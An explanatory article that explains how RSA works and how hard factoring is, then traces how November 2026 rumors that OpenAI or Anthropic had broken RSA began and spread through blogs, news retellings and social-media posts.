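# The November 2026 rumors that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken RSA encryption

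## What RSA is and what it would mean to break it

In November 2026, posts on Reddit, X and several blogs claimed that OpenAI or Anthropic, two American AI companies, had found a way to break RSA, a cipher that protects much of the internet. On 29 November, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break, and none has appeared since. On 5 December, the two companies said in a joint statement posted by Anthropic (2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used online, but they named no algorithm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is close.

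### Keys, messages and signatures

An ordinary cipher such as AES, the usual choice for files and network traffic, uses one secret key to both encrypt and decrypt a message. Two people therefore have to agree on the key before they can exchange encrypted messages, which is awkward if they have never met. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by giving each person a public key, which anyone may copy, and a private key, which the owner keeps secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a document by using the private key to compute a number, the signature, from it. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since.

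RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, does both jobs, and small numbers are enough to show how it works. Alice picks two primes, 61 and 53, multiplies them to get $n = 3233$, and picks an exponent, $e = 17$. The numbers 3233 and 17 are her public key. For the private key, she computes $(61-1)(53-1) = 3120$ and finds a number $d$ such that $17 \times d$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3120. Here $d = 2753$, because $17 \times 2753 = 46{,}801 = 15 \times 3120 + 1$.

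Bob wants to send Alice the message 65 (software converts text into numbers before encrypting it). He raises 65 to the 17th power, divides by 3233, and keeps the remainder. He can square repeatedly and take the remainder each time, which saves him from writing out the 31 digits of $65^{17}$. $65^2$ gives 992, $65^4$ gives 1232, $65^8$ gives 1547, $65^{16}$ gives 789, and multiplying by 65 once more gives 2790. Bob sends 2790. Alice raises it to the power 2753, takes the remainder in the same way, and recovers 65.

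This works because of a theorem Euler proved in the eighteenth century. Any number that shares no factor with 3233 leaves remainder 1 when it is raised to the power 3120 and divided by 3233. Bob's step and Alice's step together raise the message to the power 46,801, which is 15 times 3120, plus 1. The first 46,800 powers therefore leave remainder 1, and multiplying by the message once more gives back the message. Signing uses the same two steps in reverse order. Alice raises 65 to the power 2753 and gets the remainder 588, and anyone who raises 588 to the 17th power gets the remainder 65 and knows that she signed.

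An eavesdropper, Eve, has 3233, 17 and 2790. She doesn't have 3120, but she can calculate it once she splits 3233 into its primes. If she tries 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, the sixteenth prime, 53, divides 3233 exactly and gives 61. Then $52 \times 60 = 3120$, and she can find $d$ with Euclid's algorithm, which uses repeated division. Dividing 3120 by 17 leaves 9, dividing 17 by 9 leaves 8, and dividing 9 by 8 leaves 1. Working backward through these steps gives $1 = 2 \times 3120 - 367 \times 17$, so $d = 3120 - 367 = 2753$. Eve now has Alice's private key, so she can read whatever anyone encrypts to Alice and sign anything in Alice's name.

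Factoring was the only step that took Eve any work, and the same is true at full size. In RSA-2048, a common choice today, $n$ is 2,048 bits long (617 decimal digits), and each of its two primes is about 1,024 bits long. There are more than $2^{1000}$ primes of that length, so trying them one by one is hopeless. But a laptop can compute $d$ from the factors immediately.

Nobody has proved that Eve has to factor to read messages, or that factoring is hard, and both gaps matter for the rumor. A method that extracted 17th roots modulo 3233 directly would let her read messages without learning the primes. Cryptographers call that task the RSA problem and don't know whether it is as hard as factoring, though factoring is still the most promising published way to attack it. The case that factoring is hard is that a great many people have looked for a fast method and none has published one.

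Some of the posts tied RSA to the question of whether P equals NP. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, defined P as the problems a computer can solve efficiently and NP as those for which it can efficiently check a proposed answer. Factoring is in NP because multiplying the proposed factors checks the answer. If P equaled NP, a polynomial-time factoring method would therefore exist. But factoring could also turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ, as most researchers think they do. For this reason, Recht insisted that the security of public-key encryption does not rest on whether P equals NP. RSA relies on the narrower assumption that factoring is hard, which has less support than the belief that P and NP differ.

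### Where RSA does its work

Software rarely encrypts a whole message with RSA, because RSA is slow and a 2,048-bit key can encrypt fewer than 256 bytes at a time. Instead, it generates a one-time AES key, encrypts the message with AES, and uses RSA only to encrypt the AES key. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes this method for sending files. Older versions of TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, worked similarly. The browser generated a secret, encrypted it with the website's RSA key, and sent it to the site.

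The 2018 version, TLS 1.3, dropped that method. The browser and server now agree on a fresh key through a separate exchange, and RSA is used only for signatures, if at all. Certificate authorities use it to sign the certificates that tie a public key to a website's name, and servers use it to prove that they hold the private key that matches the certificate. Software companies also use RSA to sign their updates.

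The effect of a break depends heavily on whether RSA was used to encrypt secrets or only to sign. If someone recorded a bank's traffic ten years ago, when the bank's server still received secrets encrypted with its RSA key, they could decrypt the recordings by factoring that key. If RSA was used only for signatures, factoring the key would not decrypt the recordings, but it would let an attacker impersonate the bank from then on, or pass off malicious code as an official update.

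Much newer software uses elliptic curves instead of RSA. An elliptic-curve system has a rule for adding points on a curve; the owner adds a fixed point to itself a secret number of times and publishes the resulting point. Recovering the secret number is a different problem from factoring, so a new way to factor would not by itself recover anyone's curve key. A 256-bit curve key gives roughly the protection of a 3,072-bit RSA key. Bitcoin is the case that matters most to many readers of the rumor, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out that its signatures use elliptic curves. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), a digest of a story in MIT Technology Review, added that iMessage and WhatsApp do not rely on RSA either.

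### How hard factoring is

Trial division is a slow way to factor a large number. A better way is to write the number as a difference of two squares. For example, $3233 = 3249 - 16 = 57^2 - 4^2 = (57-4)(57+4) = 53 \times 61$. The fast general methods look for two squares, $x^2$ and $y^2$, whose difference is a multiple of $n$. Then $x - y$ often shares a prime factor with $n$, which Euclid's algorithm finds.

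With 617 digits nobody stumbles on such a pair. The number field sieve, the fastest published method for ordinary computers, assembles one from parts. A program sifts an enormous supply of numbers for the few that break up entirely into small primes. Then it solves a very large system of equations to choose a subset of them in which every prime occurs an even number of times, so that the product is a square. The running time is about

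$$\exp\left(\left(\sqrt[3]{64/9}+o(1)\right)(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln\ln n)^{2/3}\right),$$

where $\ln n$ is proportional to the length of the key, the cube root is about 1.92, and $o(1)$ stands for a correction that dies away as $n$ grows. Without the correction the formula comes to about $2^{87}$ steps for a 1,024-bit key and $2^{117}$ for a 2,048-bit key. (The US standards agency, NIST, rates RSA-2048 a little lower, at $2^{112}$.) Doubling the length of the key thus multiplies Eve's work by a billion, while Alice's own goes up about eightfold. RSA has lived off that gap since 1977. The 896-bit number that Anthropic's Stephen Weis factored in September 2026, at a cost that Eisele put at about 30 GPU-years, is still a long way down the curve from RSA-2048.

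With a quantum computer, the work of factoring would grow much more slowly as keys get longer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For $n = 15$, the powers of 2 divided by 15 leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half of 4 is 2, and $2^2 = 4$; the neighbors of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. This doesn't help an ordinary computer, because for a large $n$ the pattern is far too long to write down. A quantum computer can work on many powers at once in a superposition and make the wrong lengths cancel out, leaving the right one to measure. The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the key's length. A closely related calculation recovers elliptic-curve keys. No quantum computer yet has enough reliable quantum bits to run Shor's algorithm on a 2,048-bit number.

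Post-quantum cryptography consists of ciphers and signatures that run on today's computers and that their designers expect to withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. Most of it is based on lattices. A lattice is the grid of points that can be reached from a starting point by adding whole-number multiples of a few arrows. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, but very hard in several hundred when the arrows are far from perpendicular. ML-KEM, the main US standard for key exchange, hides its secret in a problem of this kind, a system of linear equations with small random errors added to the results. Schoolbook elimination would solve the system if there were no errors, but each round of elimination magnifies them until the secret can't be recovered.

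ML-DSA, the main standard for signatures, also uses lattices. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, so do three of the four schemes that NIST selected in July 2022. CORDIS lists the two main ones under their older names, Kyber and Dilithium. According to the same source, designers often use lattices with extra algebraic structure for speed, but this structure may make the problem easier to solve. As with factoring, nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard.

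### What "broken" can mean

People use "breaking RSA" to describe events that have little in common, and much of the alarm in November came from confusing them.

Sometimes a single product generates weak keys. *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (Ryan, 2026) describes how Ryan and Hanno Böck of the badkeys project found public keys with suspicious blocks of zeros. They traced one of the two patterns to a programming error in old versions of CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program, but did not explain the other. They recovered 603 RSA private keys. This did not break RSA itself, because the method works only when faulty software has chosen the primes badly and fails on keys with properly random primes.

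A flaw can also lie in one way of using RSA. In the bare calculation above, which cryptographers call textbook RSA, multiplying Alice's signatures on two numbers gives her signature on their product, so a forger who has two signatures can compute a third. Most real software prevents this by hashing and padding the message before signing it. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, reported an attack on the bare form that needs less computing power and could affect certain privacy services of Apple and Cloudflare. A headline that shortened "textbook RSA" to "RSA" would have misled nearly everyone who read it. The companies said the weaknesses of 5 December were in the underlying mathematics, which makes them different from a bug like CompleteFTP's. They did not say what resources any attack would require.

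At the other extreme, some advances are purely theoretical. The standard formula describes the sieve's practical speed well, but for decades it depended on unproved assumptions. In November 2026 Google Research posted a paper by Cogentic, a system of AI agents, with a randomized factoring method that provably runs in the same speed class. It was the first improvement in the proved bound since 1992. The constant in the new method is 105, compared with about 1.92 for the sieve, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026). Because the constant is in the exponent, the new method's bound for a 2,048-bit key is roughly $2^{6{,}380}$ steps, far more than trial division would need.

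In October, *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) proved that numbers can be factored without random choices in a time that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of the number. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The previous bound for such methods was the fifth root of the number, or about $2^{410}$ steps at 2,048 bits. Rousseau's bound is $C_k \times 2^{b/k}$ for a $b$-bit number, where $k can be as large as one likes. With $k = 100$, the second part is less than $2^{21}$, or about two million, and a phone could run that many steps almost instantly. But the theorem gives no value for the constant $C_{100}$, which could be larger than any number used in engineering. A journalist could truthfully write that mathematicians had shown factoring to be easier than anyone had proved before, even though the result weakens no key.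 A US government source also called Anthropic's papers on lattices "theoretical", according to *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026), but those papers do not concern RSA.

### Why polynomial time does not settle the matter

The most specific version of the rumor concerned a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, here the number of bits in the key. As Davide Castelvecchi of *Nature* put it, the time increases relatively slowly as the problem gets larger. That does not determine how long the method would take on a key of a particular size, such as 2,048 bits. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Castelvecchi but goes too far when it says this rate of growth makes the problems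 feasibly breakable.

How long the attack would take depends on the power to which $b$, the length of the key in bits, is raised. For RSA-2048, $b$ is 2,048, or $2^{11}$. The times in the table are for a single processor core that performs a billion steps a second. The last column gives the key length users would need to bring the attack back up to $2^{112}$ steps, the level at which NIST rates RSA-2048 now.

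| Steps in the method | Steps at 2,048 bits | Time on one core | Key length that restores $2^{112}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b^3$ | $2^{33}$ | 9 seconds | about 170 billion bits |
| $b^6$ | $2^{66}$ | 2,300 years | about 416,000 bits |
| $b^8$ | $2^{88}$ | 10 billion years | 16,384 bits |
| $b^{10}$ | $2^{110}$ | 40 million billion years | about 2,350 bits |

Whether a polynomial-time factoring method would break RSA in practice depends on how quickly its running time grows with key length. If the time grew as the cube of the length, RSA would be finished, because anyone with a laptop could work out anyone's private key, and a key long enough to resist would fill about 20 gigabytes. If it grew as the sixth power, a single core would be too slow, but a million cores could break a key in less than a day. Governments and large companies could do that, while a lone criminal might have to rent the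 computing power. If it grew as the tenth power, the attack would take about as much computation as the number field sieve already does, so no one could break keys in practice, and making keys 15 percent longer would restore the old security margin.

The table also favors the attacker, because it leaves out the constant in front of each power, which the definition allows to be any size. A cubic method with a constant of $2^{40}$ would need $2^{73}$ steps for the same key, more than the sixth-power method in the table. Newsroom America made the general point that a polynomial-time factoring method might still take an impractical amount of computing.

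Such bounds can be far from practical running times, as they are for testing whether a number is prime, a much easier task than factoring it. In *Deterministic Polynomial-Time Primality Testing with a Single Binomial Congruence* (2026), the exponent in the running time of a test that doesn't use randomness goes no lower than 6, even under favorable assumptions. An older algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance has the same exponent. For a 2,048-bit number, the bound is about $2^{66}$ steps, which would take about 2,300 years at a billion steps per second. Programmers instead use randomized tests, which finish in a fraction of a second with a negligible risk of error.

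An impractical polynomial-time method could still be dangerous, because exponents tend to come down once people have a method to work on. The first deterministic polynomial-time primality test, in 2002, had an exponent of 12, and Lenstra and Pomerance halved it within a few years. If the exponent of a tenth-power factoring method were also halved, RSA-2048 would go from safe to breakable on a desktop computer. The fifth power of 2,048 is $2^{55}$ steps, which would take one core about 14 months, or eight cores about two months. A cryptographer who learned of an impractical method like this would have good reason both to start replacing RSA that week and to tell the public that their bank accounts were in no danger.

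Quasipolynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential, causes the same confusion. Here the exponent grows slowly with the length of the input. A typical example is $b^{\log_2 b}$, where the exponent is 11 for a 2,048-bit key and 14 for a 16,384-bit key. At 2,048 bits this comes to $2^{121}$, slightly worse than the sieve's $2^{117}$. At 16,384 bits it comes to $2^{196}$ against the sieve's $2^{277}$, a huge improvement, but hardly anyone uses keys that large. A factoring method of this kind would be a major advance for complexity theorists, but it might make no practical difference to the security of a bank's certificates.

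A practical break is an attack that recovers real keys or forges real signatures, on computers that exist, at a price someone could pay. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a tracker page of uncertain standing that opened on 28 November, graded the evidence from "low," for rumor alone, through "mixed" and "credible" up to "confirmed," for real-size keys broken in a way that others can repeat. On 29 November the grade was "low." The scale measures how well supported a claim is but takes little account of how serious the break would be. A factoring method whose running time grew as the tenth power of the key's length would count as "credible" if outside cryptographers had checked it, yet it would threaten no one. Only "confirmed" amounts to a practical break, which for RSA-2048 would mean finding two primes of about 308 digits each whose product is somebody's public key.

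## Hearsay: how the rumor began and spread

America 2.0 found no named source for the claim that RSA had been broken, and graded the evidence "low" because all of it was hearsay. In its timeline, speculation about AI and mathematics spread on X from October, followed by anonymous posts in November and then a blog post by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, who trusted what he had heard but had not seen the work. Most of the people who passed the story on did so in dated posts, so readers can follow how the claim changed.

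### A gap in a list of theorems

By the autumn of 2026, cryptographers already had some reason to be nervous. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES. Neither affected any system in use. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the model worked on the HAWK attack largely on its own for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version of HAWK, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from about $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process.

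On 6 October, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 and called the day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some of the world's leading cryptographers were worried about where further advances would lead. The first known claim that a lab could factor large numbers came weeks later.

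Some readers noticed that OpenAI's release covered a great deal of mathematics and theoretical computer science but no cryptography. Birch made this point on 22 October, taking it from Aaronson's post. He also passed on a remark that unnamed sources had suggested the big AI companies had begun discreetly checking whether their newest internal models could break important cryptographic protocols.

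The gap is weak evidence, because the published list would look the same whether OpenAI had found something and withheld it, found nothing, or not yet tried very hard. The remark about testing is more informative, but a company can test its models against a cipher without breaking it. Birch himself looked for signs of progress on the mathematics behind everyday encryption and concluded that there was some, "but not yet where it matters most". Even at the height of the rumor, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, saw a reason to suspect that the labs were not withholding encryption breakthroughs.

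### Nine days in November

Alex Thorn, a cryptocurrency industry analyst, later traced the November posts in a thread on X, which the news aggregator Digg reproduced. The earliest claim he found, from 15 November, concerned elliptic-curve signatures, the kind Bitcoin uses. On 20 November the rumor was about a lattice problem, and on 21 November it was that a factoring method was "being close". On 24 November someone posted about the RSA rumors on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI, and there was also a claim that P = NP. Late that day Aaronson answered a question about the rumors in a comment on his blog.

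Other accounts give roughly the same start date. On 26 November, BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported that Andrew Curran, who follows the AI labs closely, had written on X that talk of cryptographic breakthroughs at the two companies had been going around for about ten days. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) also put the start in mid-November. Curran and EconoTimes may have been looking at the same posts as Thorn.

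The claim also appeared on Reddit, but no original thread from these days can be found, so the posters' claims and sources can't be checked. The same is true of the early posts on X. Thorn's trace gives dates and subjects but includes no named person who had seen a result.

Elliptic curves, lattices and factoring are separate problems, so the posts in the trace should not be counted as several reports of one discovery. Only a proof that P = NP would have covered all three. The one claim about factoring was that somebody was close, which implies that nobody had succeeded yet.

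A mathematical announcement that week made the rumor easier to believe. On 20 November, the day before the factoring claim, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reported that day, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The hypothesis is about how the prime numbers are distributed, and RSA keys are made from primes, so readers could easily assume the two were connected. America 2.0 pointed out that nobody has shown that such proofs make factoring faster. A week later, the confusion was still common enough that EconoTimes ran a story in which K33 explained that the Riemann proof did not show that Bitcoin's cryptography was broken.

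On 23 November Anthropic published a proof that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, and researchers had long regarded the question as a warm-up for P versus NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson wrote that the result had raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 percent. The claim that P = NP went around one day after the proofs were published, although they were, if anything, evidence against it. The claim may have originated in both labs' recent disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slowly any method must solve certain logic puzzles. Those puzzles are among the hardest problems in NP, so a faster method for them sounds like a step toward P = NP. But according to America 2.0, researchers at MIT described the new methods as only "slightly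 subexponential", which is far slower than the polynomial time that P = NP would require.

The two VP proofs also gave people a reason to think that the labs kept secrets. BigGo Finance reported that OpenAI said it had had its proof since 6 November, which means it had kept a famous result to itself for 17 days. Because the two companies' recent results were so similar, Curran concluded that if one had found a certain algorithm, the other probably had too. This was a reasonable guess, but it could turn a rumor about one company into a rumor about both without any new information.

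### What Aaronson wrote

Aaronson's word carried more weight than an anonymous account's because he is a well-known theorist of computational complexity and quantum computing, used to work for OpenAI, and writes a blog widely read by the people who would hear of such a result. His best-known post on the subject is dated 25 November, though later reports disagree about the date. It appeared shortly after 1 p.m. Austin time and refers to Thanksgiving, which fell on 26 November, as "tomorrow".

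Aaronson wrote *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) just after OpenAI had settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, mainly to convey how much mathematics the AI companies were solving. Only three short paragraphs, near the end, discuss cryptography. He first predicted that further surprising algorithms would follow and that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems." Then, because people had been "hounding" him, he added that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources," that the labs were holding back "one or more bombshells in that area."

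Aaronson was "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were, and said he would stay that way until he saw details or heard directly from somebody at a lab. He worried that the exact statements had been garbled in "a game of Telephone". His post mentions neither RSA nor factoring. The only cryptosystem he named was ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method, and he mentioned it only to tell readers worried about their Bitcoin to look elsewhere for rumors. Around the same time, he said that what he was confident of fell short of polynomial-time factoring.

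Still, his wording gave readers some reason for alarm. "That area" refers to the subject of the previous sentence, algorithms that break cryptosystems in use. Together, the two sentences suggest that the labs already had such an algorithm, although he was making a forecast in the first and repeating what other people had told him in the second.

On 27 November, Aaronson distinguished much more clearly between what he knew and the rumors he had heard. *Every call* (2026) is a comic sketch in which he takes a Thanksgiving phone call from an invented financial newsletter whose writer wants to know which cryptocurrencies to sell. He says he has "specific information" about a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis that the labs will soon release, and that it will not put any deployed system in imminent danger. He has also heard "endless rumors and speculations" about other results, some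 of which would be dangerous if they were real, but he has no "specific, actionable information" about those.

In two days, he went from being unsure what the secret was to having specific information about it. He may have learned more in between, or felt free to say more. Either way, the 27 November version deserves more weight because it distinguishes what he knew from what he had heard.

Aaronson also gave two reasons for taking the dangerous rumors seriously. Many earlier rumors about mathematical results at the labs had turned out to be true, and he thought it would be "astonishing" luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians intact. The first is a reason to trust the gossip in general, though the earlier rumors he had in mind were about theorems that the labs wanted to publish. The second is about what is likely to happen to cryptography as a whole, not RSA in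 particular, and it would be just as strong if he had heard no rumors.

### The retellings

BigGo Finance first posted its story about seven hours after the "bombshells" post and updated it later on 26 November. Its opening sentence said Aaronson had claimed that OpenAI or Anthropic, or possibly both, might have found a way to factor large integers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. This was an anonymous rumor from which Aaronson had distanced himself. The rest of the article was more careful, and even its headline said experts were cooling the frenzy.

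BigGo Finance had made Aaronson look like the source of the factoring claim. The next day, EconoTimes wrongly reported, in both its headline and its article, that he had rejected the rumors of a practical factoring method. In the sketch he posted that afternoon, he wrote that he was "forced to take such rumors seriously".

Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, proposed another origin. He too had heard that several large AI organizations had broken mainstream encryption. When Google Research published six AI-written papers on 25 November, one of them on factoring, he concluded that they "didn't break anything" and were very likely what the rumor had been about. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the rumor was about ten days old by then and concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Word of Google's papers could have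 leaked early and been linked to the wrong companies, but nobody has produced evidence of that. It seems more likely that the papers renewed interest in an existing rumor, since anyone searching for news of AI and factoring that day would have found them.

Axios had reported, citing more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their unreleased models were safe to release. According to BigGo Finance, people on social media began to ask whether a mathematical breakthrough was the real reason the companies were holding the models back. As BigGo Finance described it, the Axios report gave no evidence that it was.

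*Nature* took up the rumor on 26 November, asking in its headline whether AI had just cracked internet encryption. It also wrote, as America 2.0 noted, that "the rumours could not be confirmed". The *Guardian* followed on 28 November with a headline about "bombshell" revelations that could cause global chaos, but it also stated that no AI company had made any concrete announcement about encryption.

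The *Guardian* story appeared in Hebrew the same morning. ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי* (2026) reported that AI might have cracked decades-old mathematical problems that banks and government agencies rely on. Its headline changed Aaronson's word "bombshell" to "bomb". The report also included a leading mathematician's suggestion that perhaps everybody was keeping quiet because the implications were so large. This treated silence as a kind of evidence. Silence would be consistent with an enormous secret, but it would also be expected if there were no RSA break to announce.

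By 29 November, people with large followings were repeating the factoring version as something they had heard privately. Lemmer-Webber (2026), a programmer known for work on the standard behind the social network Mastodon, posted there that "a breakthrough in factoring primes may be out soon", citing "various channels". The post was plainly labeled as rumor. It also advised people to check old keys and move from RSA to elliptic curves, which Lemmer-Webber thought was a good idea whether or not the rumor was true. But anyone who had heard the 15 November version, about elliptic-curve signatures, would have worried about moving to elliptic curves.

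The same day, Elon Musk wrote on X that he was hearing the rumor "from a few people". According to Tangermann, he was referring to RSA-2048. Musk did not name the people or give details of a method. His post brought the rumor to a far larger audience, but added only that he had heard it too.

Another post that weekend fed the rumor, apparently unintentionally. Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September, shared a link to the site of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, where 21 cryptographers promised a statement they had not yet published. The link seemed to support the rumor because Weis was known for factoring and worked at one of the two suspected companies, and the group's name suggested that there had been an incident. Weis later said that the group was independent of Anthropic.

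On Monday, 30 November, the German cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing the claim about RSA-2048, and Tangermann's headline turned the review into a warning that RSA "May Have Been Cracked". MIT Technology Review published its own account that day. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine said the speculation began with Aaronson's post and then "coalesced" into a rumor about factoring. If Thorn's dates are right, this order is wrong, because the factoring claim was circulating four days before the post. The magazine also said it was too early to assess the threat.

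Newsroom America published a second article about an hour and a half after its summary. It repeated much of the same material, often in nearly the same words, but in the outlet's own voice. A reader who saw all three pieces could count three reports of a possible factoring breakthrough, but they all came from one piece of reporting, which was based on a blog post whose author said he didn't know what had been found.

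The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi contradicted the rumors on 30 November, describing a forthcoming Anthropic paper as "very significant" but no threat to RSA, according to Newsroom America. This agreed with Aaronson, who had written three days earlier that an important theoretical result was about to appear. These were the only two statements that described a particular result, and both were evidence against an RSA emergency.

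### Who had seen anything

The paper came out that day. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson wrote that many cryptographers had been briefed on it beforehand. The paper was about lattices, and its attack needs a quantum computer. Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano cryptocurrency, was among those who knew, and he had found a way to show that he knew without revealing the secret.

Hoskinson posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title on X. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that nobody can turn back into the text, and changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string. Hoskinson could later reveal the title and let everyone compute the hash, which would prove that he had known the title on the day he posted. But anyone could also guess a title, hash it, and check whether it matched. The title of a mathematics paper is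 easier to guess than a random password because it uses a limited vocabulary in a fairly predictable order. Michael DeBono had two AI models, Gemini and Fable, generate plausible titles until one of them matched.

This is the only testimony in the chain that outsiders could check before the paper appeared. The match showed that Hoskinson knew of a real, unpublished result about lattices. No one has offered a hash or any other comparable evidence for a factoring method.

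The briefings also help explain how Aaronson could have been right that he had "multiple reliable sources." Several people who attended such briefings could each have told him, truthfully, that a major cryptanalysis result was coming. He later compared the secret to a cat in a bag. He had heard it meowing and was almost certain it was there, while other people told him the bag also held venomous snakes and live Ebola. The cat turned out to be the lattice result, but for the snakes and the Ebola he still had only rumors "whose chain of custody I can't trace."

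Aaronson was nearly certain that a secret existed, but as people repeated his claim, it became near-certainty about RSA. Much of the public discussion seems to have gone wrong this way. His sources could have been independent of each other and still have told him nothing about RSA. If ten people confirm that there is a big secret, there very likely is one, but their agreement doesn't make it more likely to be a factoring method unless some of them know what it is.

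Musk and Lemmer-Webber were the people who said publicly, under their own names, that they had heard the rumor about RSA itself. Musk cited a "few people" and Lemmer-Webber cited "various channels". Guillemet had heard a vaguer claim about mainstream encryption. None of the three said they had seen an algorithm or spoken to someone who had. The rumor was already at least ten days old when they spoke, so they could easily have been hearing the same few posts repeated by different acquaintances.

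Several reports of an RSA break are much stronger evidence if they are independent than if they all repeat one source. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone gives a break a 1 percent chance before hearing any rumor, and that each report is three times as likely to appear if there is a break as if there isn't. Four independent reports multiply the odds by $3^4 = 81$, from 1:99 to 81:99, a probability of about 45 percent. If all four go back to one anonymous post, they count as a single report, and the odds rise only to 3:99, or about 3 percent. Nobody outside the chain knows how many separate sources there were, so the right figure lies somewhere between the two. But no report included a detail missing from the others, such as a running time, a key size that somebody had factored or the name of a person who had checked the work, which suggests that the number of sources was close to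 one.

Vague posts could still have come from people who knew of a dangerous result, since they would have had good reason to keep the details to themselves. On 5 December, both companies said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some internet cryptography, and they withheld the details. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) draws on press reports to describe non-public advances at both companies that are separate from the lattice papers. So the general belief that the labs were hiding something in cryptography was correct, and these findings support it better than the lattice papers alone would have. But they don't show that the early posters knew about them. The companies named no algorithm, so nobody outside them can say whether any of the mid-November posts described these findings, and almost any announcement of this kind would have made a vague rumor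 about secret codebreaking look well founded.

### From lattices to RSA

A lattice result could have become a rumored RSA break through a few omissions, without anyone lying. The title that DeBono recovered begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices". Dropping "quasi", a change few people outside complexity theory would notice, turns the result into a polynomial-time attack, and dropping "quantum" makes it one that runs on existing computers. If the person telling the story also says "public-key encryption" instead of "lattices", most listeners will think of RSA, because it is the example they know. The story is then about a polynomial-time attack on RSA with ordinary computers, which is the most specific form of the rumor.

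Factoring could also have entered the rumor through attempts to explain the lattice result. It is hard to explain to a layman why quantum attacks matter without mentioning Shor's algorithm, which factors numbers. Aaronson's own account of the result mentions "Shor's factoring algorithm" to give an idea of what kind of machine the attack would need. A listener who remembered the words "AI", "quantum", "encryption" and "factoring" a day later might well connect them incorrectly. Two true stories also lent the rumor support. Weis had factored a large number with Claude's help, though by organizing computing power and not with a new algorithm. Google DeepMind researchers had also reported that month that AI agents, under human supervision, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems.

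The dates fit this account fairly well. In Thorn's trace, the lattice claim appears on 20 November and the factoring claim on the 21st. Lemmer-Webber's post said the factoring breakthrough "may be out soon". Two days before, Aaronson had written that the labs would soon release a major result, meaning a theoretical one that posed no imminent danger. The lattice papers came out the next day, but no factoring method did. The "soon" in Lemmer-Webber's post may have originally referred to the lattice work.

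If that is what happened, the retelling also reversed the practical lesson. A break of RSA would be a reason to move to the post-quantum standards faster. The lattice result did not affect RSA, but it raised doubts about the kind of mathematics those standards use.

However, this reconstruction has gaps. Nobody has found the post or conversation in which the claim about lattices became one about primes, and the one-day gap between the two claims is weak evidence that the first led to the second. The elliptic-curve claim of 15 November is a bigger problem. It came before the lattice claim in Thorn's trace, so it could have come from the lattice briefings only if a garbled account of them had already leaked. It may equally have come from one of the withheld findings, from guesses about OpenAI's October list, or from someone who made it up.

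Zvi says much of the early talk looks like a misinterpretation of Aaronson. This is convincing for the days after 25 November, and BigGo Finance's opening sentence is a clear example of such a misinterpretation. But it can't explain how the factoring rumor began, because people were already asking Aaronson about it when he started writing.

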